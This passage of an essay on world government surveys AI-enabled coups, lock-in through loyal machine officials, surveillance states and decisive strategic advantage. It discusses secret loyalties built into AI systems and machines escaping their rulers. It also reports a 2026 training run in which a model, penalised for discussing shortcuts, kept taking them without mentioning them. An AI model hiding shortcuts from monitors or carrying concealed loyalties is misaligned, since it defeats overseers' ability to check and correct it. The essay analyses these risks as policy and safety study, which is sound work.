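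- Supervisors who have not read whatever the official has been reading check its plans for anything disastrous.
- If some argument keeps changing the officials' goals, the institution stops them from hearing it. In the extreme case it halts philosophy, or technological progress as a whole.

Voting removes random errors but does little about shared ones. If one copy finds an argument against the regime convincing, the others probably will too, whatever order they hear it in. The last precaution would deal with this, but it would also cause the kind of stagnation that Caplan thought would suit a totalitarian world.

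Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the machines' goals could be kept stable than that information could be stored or rebels defeated. Even so, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, had named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could shape the distant future. He called his earlier treatment, which linked to informal notes by Jess Riedel, "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues' 2022 report, which grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel, deals better with that lack of rigour than with whether anyone would build such a society.

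### Taking power without supporters

In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He had also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the first country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. He expected any world government to begin democratically, but feared what it might become.

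*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how that could happen to an established democracy. A would-be dictator today needs many people to obey him, and soldiers often refuse to take part in a coup. AI that surpassed human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking could remove this obstacle in three ways.

A head of state could openly make machines loyal to himself. During a crisis, the army might hurriedly buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the president, before anyone had settled which comes first. Or the loyalty could be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its research systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, including some the army bought. The third danger is that a few people get sole use of the most capable systems, which would give them more expert help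 than everyone else combined. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one company might be able to run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030, if AI becomes as efficient as the brain.

After the coup, the ruler could replace even his closest allies. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little because he would not need the strikers. Davidson and colleagues think he might stay in power indefinitely, but that if he controlled only one country, others could still prevent this.

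A world government would have no countries outside it, and with a single army and civil service, a plotter would have to capture only one of each. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, have auditors search it for hidden loyalties, and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A world government could follow all of this advice, and the result would resemble the arrangement Deudney favoured, in which no part of a union can overpower the rest. But Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power.

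### Cameras and protests in China

Nobody has run a government with machine officials, but several countries already use AI to watch their citizens. The best evidence on whether this helps a regime comes from China.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local records of unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

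The unrest probably does cause the purchases. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software, so to rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest, such as thunderstorms on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The software also seems to reduce protests. Weather that usually leads to protests led to fewer of them in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Similar software bought by other government offices made no such difference. Police forces that bought more facial recognition hired fewer officers afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Within two years of a first contract linked to unrest, AI firms had produced about 49% more software, some of it for commercial customers, and they became three times as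 likely to start exporting.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These countries' political institutions tend to decline at about the same time, though the technology may not be the cause.

These results show that AI can reduce protest, but not that it makes a regime last longer. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. If Caplan is right that crowds did not end totalitarian rule in Russia or China, facial recognition protects rulers against one of the lesser threats.

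Surveillance may nevertheless change how a government treats people. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, notes that a dictator usually cannot tell his determined enemies from people who are merely dissatisfied, since both have reason to hide their views. The dictator therefore wins goodwill with schools, clinics and other services, so that the moderates stay at home and the radicals cannot raise a crowd. Once he can identify the radicals, arresting them costs less than providing these services, and he has less reason to please everyone else.

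Xu tested this using China's Golden Shield Project, which began with population databases and internet surveillance and later added street cameras. Counties completed the project at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had the system with changes over the same period in counties without it. Counties with the system spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also spent less on welfare and farming and provided fewer public goods.

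Xu's argument is a serious warning to anyone who hopes that cheap surveillance would make a world government gentle. It applies only to dictatorships, because voters can remove a government that closes their clinics. But a world dictator who could identify every radical would have even less reason to provide clinics, since nobody could leave for a country with better ones.

### What frightened people tell a ruler

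East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers rather than cameras, and by the late 1980s about one East German in a hundred was an unofficial informer. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared places on either side of the borders between Stasi districts that recruited informers at different rates. Long after Germany reunified in 1990, people in the more heavily watched places trusted one another and their institutions less, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed.

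Digital surveillance may do less of this damage because it does not require friends and colleagues to inform on one another. A world government with good sensors could then watch people more closely than the Stasi did and arouse less resentment. Such a government would be easier to run, and its subjects might take longer to notice what they had lost.

East Germany's regime fell in 1989 despite all its informers. The Soviet Union was no longer willing to prop it up, and Hungary had opened its border with Austria, which let East Germans escape to the West. This supports Caplan's view that events outside a country can end a regime that has little to fear from its own people.

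A ruler can use informers and cameras to find out who hates him, but he also needs to know when something is going wrong. Caplan argues that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news because a warning sounds like dissent, and therefore like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about 30 million people starved, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist.

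Caplan's history suggests that a government this badly informed would not soon collapse. Stalin and Mao both survived their mistakes, which hurt their subjects most.

The problem is especially awkward for a world government meant to prevent disasters. Caplan thinks totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better at dealing with those they take seriously. Stalin got a nuclear bomb very quickly by making it the whole economy's first priority. So a world government created out of fear of disasters might respond to them forcefully but learn of them too late. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government had announced the accident. A world government would have been in charge of both power stations, and might have kept the Swedish finding quiet.

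Sensors could replace some of the people who are too frightened to report problems such as radiation. But somebody still has to tell the ruler that his policy is failing, and a sensor can't do that. An AI adviser could, if it were honest with him.

### Would machine officials be loyal?

Every part of this argument that relies on machine officials assumes that somebody can make them loyal and check that they stay loyal. Finnveden and colleagues expect supervisors to read the officials' thoughts for signs of doubt. Current AI models provide an early test of this, because many write out their reasoning before they answer and their makers can read it.

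*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer, since the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If a ruler penalised disloyal reasoning in his machines, they might likewise remain disloyal but stop showing it in their reasoning. Human subjects have always responded to punishment in this way. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and a careful regime could adopt the same rule. But it would still have to act when it found a disloyal AI official. If it deleted that system and trained replacements until one's reasoning looked loyal, it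 would still be selecting for reasoning that looks loyal, which may have some of the same effect as a penalty.

One training run with a 2026 model does not show that loyal machines are impossible. The regime that Finnveden and colleagues describe would also have advantages that Google lacks. It could ban competing systems and spend decades studying its own. Its machines would need to be only about as capable as people. It could also inspect its machines' internal computations instead of relying on what they wrote.

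The problem is worse for someone who seizes power quickly. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who uses AI to take over a country must trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI has goals of its own, he will have removed everyone who could have stopped it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody learns to control advanced AI, machines that nobody intended to put in charge will probably end up ruling. Disloyal machines might therefore bring down a dictator without freeing his subjects.

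### Tyranny or extinction

In 1997 Bostrom proposed a world government because he feared small groups would destroy the world. Several critics have since argued that this fear is itself dangerous.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, puts the argument in Christian terms. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that the Antichrist would take over by talking constantly about existential risk. In his account, people who fear nuclear weapons or AI demand a global authority to control these technologies, and to control AI it would have to watch the world's computers. Thiel thinks the result would be a one-world tyranny that people had accepted to be safe.

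Caplan had made a secular version of the argument 17 years earlier. He observed that totalitarian movements all claim the world faces some terrible evil that justifies great sacrifices, and he feared that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the reason for a world government. He was answering the journalist Robert Wright, who had asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, by letting inspectors search them for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan called this best-case thinking, because a government with the power to search every freezer might use it for more than finding anthrax.

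This is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who offers to save the world in return for power, but it is not evidence about the size of the danger, since a politician can exploit a real threat as easily as an invented one. Caplan accepts this, writing that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without drastic action.

Hanson has warned that a world government could itself cause extinction. He compared it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. Even if the chance of a suicidal mood is only one in 1,000 each month, that person has just a 37% chance of surviving the roughly 1,000 months it takes to reach age 83. When there are many independent countries, one of them can make a fatal choice and the others will carry on.

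Having many separate governments limits the damage from one government's ruinous economic policy or ban on some vital technology, but not from grey goo or a large nuclear war, where one country's fatal choice could kill everybody. For those risks, having more governments adds to the danger because there are more of them to make the mistake.

Defenders of a world authority can also reply that extinction is at least as permanent as tyranny. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance of disaster within 1,000 years would be 84%.

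Suppose a world government would eliminate that risk but bring Caplan's 25% chance of a lasting tyranny, and that the tyranny would be as bad as extinction. Over 1,000 years, the world government is then the safer choice if the risk without it is above about 2.8% a century. Ord's figure is far higher, at about 17% a century, so the government would only have to reduce the risk to 14% to break even. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% a century should reject a world government even if it would eliminate the risk.

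The comparison also depends on how long the tyranny lasts. A regime with an even chance of lasting 1,000 years has only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting 10,000, if its yearly risk of collapse stays the same. Once it fell, the survivors could start again, which nobody can do after extinction. But if Finnveden and colleagues are right about what AGI could do, the tyranny might not end, and Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction.

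Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values. They suggest an institution that only a few approved processes could change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could enforce a ban on the worst weapons and leave other laws to the voters. Building it might require some of the same techniques as a permanent dictatorship, including machine officials whose loyalty never changes. Whoever built these officials could give them a secret loyalty, which the voters would have to discover before the machines took over the police.

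## 2008 to today: one decisive lead, or a treaty between powers

A regime run by loyal machines would first have to gain power over existing countries. Superintelligence might make this possible by giving one project a lead that nobody could resist. It might also help rival powers agree on a common authority and trust one another to keep the agreement.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Whoever has one can turn the world into a singleton, but may choose not to. Bostrom thought a machine might gain this advantage by reaching strong superintelligence even a few months before its nearest rival. That depends on how much it could do in those months, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008.

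### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself until it suddenly becomes vastly more capable.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose engineers build tools that help them build better tools. They keep the best ones to themselves until they can undercut competitors in most of the world's industries. The nearest real case he knew was the project of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed a rapidly improving set of computer tools in 1962. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from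 a large community of people who make and use them.

Yudkowsky thought AI was different because, unlike Engelbart's engineers, it could redesign its own mind. He pointed out that humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have made major changes to the brain's design. If such small changes produced a species that does science, a few more might matter as much. Hanson thought people owed much of their power to the knowledge they had accumulated since they learned to talk. He compared a mind to a city. Somebody could lay out a better New York in the desert, but few New Yorkers would move there, because a city's value lies mostly in what it already contains.

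Hanson calculated that an AI's capability would need to double about sixty times for it to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. If this happened in a week, its capability would double every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect growth that fast, except perhaps after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, and then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI got nanotechnology. He added that his argument would still hold if the explosive part took two years.

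Since then, Hanson has been right that accumulated knowledge matters. Today's leading systems learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and companies train them in huge data centres rather than basements. But a handful of companies build most of the best systems, without assembling them from parts made by thousands of specialists, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

The two also disagreed about copying. Hanson thought the pioneers of farming and industry had gained less than those of the change that first made humans special, mainly because ideas had become easier to copy. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the rest from their neighbours copying or marrying them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it still needed the rest of the economy.

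Yudkowsky replied that it depends on the technology. Progress might be so smooth that nobody could dominate even if everyone kept secrets, or steep enough that a secretive project could pull ahead unless the others shared their work. Or there might be a "cliff", where one more discovery would let somebody take over even if everyone had shared everything until then. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep but AI had a cliff.

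Hanson worried that talk of a race with a single winner could start one. If two powers each believe the other wants total victory, both will hoard their discoveries and prepare to fight. Yudkowsky thought such talk could be self-fulfilling only where progress was steep. More careful language will not prevent a sudden jump in AI ability if one is coming. But if progress is gradual, people who warn that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world may be helping to start the race.

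### What a six-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every *D* months, a project that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its pursuer. A six-month lead is therefore worth very different amounts at different rates of growth:

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| year | 1.4 times |
| three months | 4 times |
| month | 64 times |
| week | 67 million times |

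Combining two of Yudkowsky's figures gives an AI that improves between a hundredfold and a millionfold over two years. At that rate, an AI with a six-month lead would be better than its rival by a factor of between 3 and 32.

Whether a factor of 64 is decisive depends on how large the project already is. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace (2014), one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. But a project with a $100 billion budget could reach the same two levels with a hundredfold and a tenfold increase, respectively.

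In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, and won the ground war in 100 hours. For a six-month lead to match a 25-year lead from that period, technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as it did then.

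But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought a country one generation ahead in weapons probably couldn't safely disarm a nuclear rival, but a country many generations ahead might. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a leader could get far enough ahead even if AI improved gradually.

The formula assumes that both projects improve in the same way, six months apart, so a leader that is 64 times as capable as its rival this year will still be 64 times as capable next year. That multiple grows only if the leader also improves faster, perhaps because its better AI does better research.

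Copying and theft shorten the lead. If a spy delivers the leader's latest system to a rival every two months, the rival is never more than two months behind, and the factor of 64 falls to at most 4. Shulman and Armstrong note that espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up with the United States on the atomic bomb. But a stolen AI needs computers to run on, so a rival with few of them would remain behind.

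Diminishing returns could end the lead. Suppose each power's capability doubles every month for four months, then stops growing at 16 times its starting level. If the rival starts two months after the leader, it draws level four months later. The leader therefore has its full advantage for only two months, which may not be enough time to build an army. Growth this fast would have to slow eventually. If capability doubled every month for four years, the length of the American nuclear monopoly, it would increase about 280 trillion-fold.

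Hanson also doubted that a single number could describe what an AI can do. A machine might design weapons 64 times as fast as its rivals and still have to wait for a factory to make them.

### Why a leader might hold back

A project with a decisive advantage could choose not to use it. Bostrom argued that human leaders might hold back because they dislike large risks, follow moral rules, disagree among themselves or are unsure how far ahead they are. One member of Grace's reading group gave the example of a gamble with an even chance of world domination or destruction. The United States would probably have refused it in 1945, but a machine that valued every additional galaxy as much as the last might accept.

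Yudkowsky illustrated this with made-up numbers for a machine with no concern for people. It would get 10 units of whatever it wants by trading with the world and 1,000 by taking everything. This resembles Bostrom's merge-or-be-destroyed argument of 1997, except that the machine lacks the human scruples that Hal Finney had hoped would prevent an attack.

But Yudkowsky thought a well-designed superintelligence could make a good singleton. He imagined it setting up better rules for the world and then fading into the background. He called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". In his view, many powers able to attack one another would waste vast resources on defence and the race to the stars, and nobody could stop the cruellest of them from torturing captive minds.

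Hanson replied that many people would see an attempt to give any AI this much power as an act of war against them, however fair its makers tried to be. He added that if the explosive growth took two years and outsiders noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

### An agreement before anyone wins

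*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how far the history of nuclear weapons was a guide to controlling AI. Two years later, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong concluded that countries would have more to gain from an AI treaty than from a nuclear one, but would find the AI treaty harder to agree on and enforce.

Countries would gain more from a treaty on superintelligence than from one on nuclear weapons, because deterrence gives them some protection against a new nuclear power but little against a superintelligence that gets out of control or lets its owner dominate them. The treaty would be harder to negotiate because AI could also bring better medicine and greater wealth. It would be harder to enforce because AI research needs only skilled people and computers. A country caught with a secret bomb factory can still face sanctions, but one that secretly built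 a superintelligence might be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out.

Without a treaty, each country has a reason to take risks that are bad for everyone, because it would keep most of the benefits of winning, while an accident could kill people everywhere. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can skimp on safety to finish sooner. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, and so can information about how well each team is doing. A team that learns it is slightly behind knows that a little less testing might put it in front. An inspection scheme that revealed each country's progress without limiting it could therefore make the race more dangerous.

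Countries may find it easier to agree while they don't know who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the United States and China could promise in advance to share some future resources. Suppose each has an even chance of winning everything, and half of the resources would give either country 95% of what it wants. A promise to share equally is then worth 95 to each, while the gamble is worth 50. But if the United States wins, it gets 100 by breaking its promise and only 95 by keeping it. China should therefore sign only if something will still hold the winner to the promise after it has won.

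The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty to stop the race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous AI development until it can continue without catastrophic risks, though they concede that governments do not yet have the political will. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could impose sanctions on a country that continued dangerous development and, as a last resort, make narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to assist with reasonable measures against them, or at least not get in the way.

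Such a treaty would leave every country with its own government, but its members would claim the right to overrule all of them on AI. If the members included the great powers, they would have many of the powers of a world government over AI, though none of them could be sure the others would act.

A treaty requires a shared interest in stopping. Verification cannot create that interest, an article in War on the Rocks observes, as Stalin's bomb programme also showed. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw few signs of it. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China.

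### An agreement between superintelligent powers

If several powers had superintelligence and none could defeat the rest, they might still unite by treaty. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, they could then avoid wars, settle space at the best pace for everyone, test new kinds of AI before using them, and guarantee everybody a minimum standard of living. That guarantee would require some control of population, since software minds can copy themselves faster than any economy can grow.

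The powers would have to agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose one power thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and its rival thinks it has a 60% chance. Both expect war to destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. The first will accept no less than 56% of the total, and the second no less than 48%. These demands add up to 104%, so they cannot make a deal. If they agreed on the odds, their minimum demands would add up to 80%, and they could share the remaining 20%. Superintelligent advisers might help them agree on the odds if each side were willing to reveal its real strength.

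They would also have to make sure everyone kept the agreement. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests having an AI detect and punish violations. Rival powers have never had an enforcer they could all trust with enough military power to bind them, although the American states did create a federal government with power over themselves. An AI might be easier to trust than foreign officials if every party could inspect how it worked.

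Such an AI would be a singleton, since none of the countries that created it could overrule it. The countries might limit it to enforcing the treaty, but they would have to find any secret loyalty in it before they gave it weapons. Yudkowsky's fallback plan in 2008 was similar. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he wanted uploads to create a kind of constitutional operating system, which they could change only by something like a majority vote.

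The powers might not have long to negotiate. Bostrom thought a second technological leap could give one superintelligence a decisive advantage over the others, even if the first leap had not.

### A nanny for the human race

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had written about the Extropians, proposed a more limited guardian. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he described a machine only mildly more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would stop people from misusing nanotechnology, and from building a more powerful AI until they knew how to do so safely. Its designers would make it very reluctant to change its own goals or quickly become more intelligent, and would require it to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

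The nanny's limits make it easier to trust but also easier to defeat. If the nanny does not improve, a hidden project that starts with a hundredth of its capability and doubles every month would overtake it in less than seven months. The nanny would need very thorough surveillance to find every such project before then. It would not need to attack anyone, though. A member of Grace's reading group pointed out that such a guardian could disable the rival's computers.

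The nanny would be a world government with a narrow purpose and a fixed term, if it kept to both. Whether people should accept it depends partly on how likely a disaster is without it. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, later complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discussed the worst outcomes as if they had shown them to be likely, when they had shown only that they were possible. If he is right, 200 years of supervision is harder to justify.

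### How close the leaders are in 2026

No company has a large lead among the models the public can see. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest ones, and the company in first place in public rankings has changed often.

A short lead may not give much advantage. If capability doubled every three months, for example, a company one month ahead of its nearest rival would be only about 1.3 times as capable.

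The best models that anyone can download are some months behind the leading models. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek release strong downloadable models. Unless companies stop releasing such models, much of what a leader achieves will soon be available to anyone with enough computers.

But the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. If one company releases its models after two months and another after six, the second is four months further ahead than the rankings suggest. A secret lead would also be especially useful for extending that lead, because a company can use an unreleased model to develop the next one.

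The rankings are therefore good evidence that no company has a large lead in the products it sells, but weaker evidence about what companies have internally. They also cannot rule out the cliff Yudkowsky described, because competitors may be close together just before one of them makes the decisive discovery.

### A common project, threats or shares

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. The project's board would control the AGI by default. If the AGI soon built a superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm every army without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. A private company is less likely to gain this power, because its government can watch it and take it over first.

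Forethought suggests that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, though it does not claim that such a project would be best overall. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Members would have fixed shares of the vote, so that a country could not gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. Their agreement would expire after some years, so that they could design a permanent one with help from better AI. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty.

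This arrangement would help prevent a dictatorship but might make a world government more likely. As Forethought acknowledges, a coalition would be stronger than one country, could include the whole supply chain for advanced chips, and would have fewer rivals able to threaten it. The expiry date protects members from one another if each keeps some control over the machines. But outsiders could not force a coalition with a superintelligence to renegotiate, so they would have to trust its promises or try to stop it beforehand.

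In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the great powers prevent one another from getting a decisive lead. If one tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies or cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Each country would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

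This plan needs no central authority and is meant to keep the world multipolar. It turns Hanson's remark about having a year to destroy the machine into a policy, and it has the same weakness, because rivals must notice the project while they can still stop it. They must also roughly agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, or one may bomb a data centre that another considers harmless. Small countries that cannot carry out sabotage would depend on the great powers.

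Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. Threats between governments might help with the first danger, but would do little about small groups unless governments also kept dangerous technology away from them.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposed that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments all over the world, instead of looking first to a world authority as he had before. He thought this would be more practical than a new international project, especially if AGI was close, because companies, shares and property law already exist. People in many countries would gain if any of these companies succeeded, so they would have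 less reason to fear a foreign company winning.

The plan spreads wealth more widely than power. A shareholder in Kenya might receive a generous dividend but have no say in what the machines did. Forethought warns that once a company has AGI, its chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. The host government could also seize the company, and foreign shareholders would have no army to prevent it. Bostrom wanted safeguards against this, but they would have to hold even when the government valued the company more than its own reputation with investors.

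## 2019 to today: policing everyone to prevent catastrophe

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) returns to the small groups that had worried him in 1997. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided one by luck rather than care, and that no one can uninvent a technology.

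Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. But the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that in 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could have asked his colleagues to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, bombs destroy a few cities, and the government might then confiscate all the glass and batteries it can find, raid homes and execute people on the spot for keeping forbidden materials.

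### Policing and governance

The hypothesis is that technology, if it keeps developing, will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

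- Governments cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

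He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some countries refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
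| 2b | Very many people gain by doing slight harm that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | Neither reliably, though more caution might help |

A world government is one way to provide global governance, but each country could do its own preventive policing. Effective policing within countries does not guarantee cooperation between them. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very effective at taxing and conscripting their own people. A government with perfect control over its citizens could still launch a first strike, and might find it easier to do so. A world authority could also dismantle every nuclear weapon while monitoring hardly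 any private citizens.

Some dangers would require both policing citizens and compelling countries that refuse to do so. If a single release of an engineered germ could kill billions, a country that didn't police its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom notes that compelling it need not take a world government in the usual sense, since one sufficiently dominant superpower could do it.

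The policing has to be extremely reliable because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose one person in a million would attack, about 8,000 people today. Suppose also that the number needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. With no policing, the chance that there are enough attackers is about 98%. Halving the number of attackers would lower that chance only to 90%. Stopping 99% of the 8,000 would leave 80 attackers and a 48% chance of devastation, and stopping 99.9% would still leave a 23% chance.

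### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom illustrates this kind of policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI and people check on the officers.

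He writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. He does not claim that this is the actual cost, and he gives no breakdown. A press article quoted in BillK's *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* (2019), a post on the successor to the Extropians' mailing list, wrongly gives the figure as the price of one tag. In 2019, $140 per person would have been about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates, and less than 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. Today it would be about 0.9% at market rates.

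AI would have to do nearly all the watching. Each person is awake for about 5,800 hours a year and an officer works about 2,000, so watching everyone with human officers alone would take almost three officers for every citizen.

The table gives a rough estimate of what that would cost. It assumes the tag records for 16 hours a day at low quality (100 kilobits a second), and a second of video and sound is about 100 tokens, the units in which AI models process data. The assumed price is 10 cents per million tokens, roughly the price of using small commercial models in 2025. In the cheaper version, the tag sorts its own recordings and sends only a tenth of them.

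| Cost per person per year | Tag sends everything | Tag sends a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Tag at $50, replaced every two years | $25 | $25 |
| Data transmission at $1 a gigabyte | $263 | $26 |
| AI analysis | $210 | $21 |
| Officers at $10 an hour, for one minute of alarms a week | $9 | $9 |
| **Total** | **$507** | **$81** |

For 8 billion people, the full version would cost about $4 trillion a year, or 3.4% of world output, and the cheaper one about $650 billion, or 0.5%. Bostrom's tag uploads everything, so on these assumptions $140 is too low for the system he describes but more than enough for one that sorts first. The price of AI has been falling quickly, so most of the cost may soon be in the tags and the data. The estimate leaves out the police who respond to alarms and the cost of making people wear the tags, and it assumes that buying on this scale would not drive prices up.

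Employing officers to review alarms is affordable only if alarms are rare. Reviewing one minute of alarms per person each week would take about 3.5 million officers, and one minute a day would take 24 million. Most alarms would be false because the people being sought are very rare. Bostrom suggests that 100 random citizens could watch each suspicious clip and vote on whether to pass it to the authorities. But if everyone set off a minute of alarms a week, everyone would have to spend 100 minutes a week watching clips of strangers.

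### What is new since 1997

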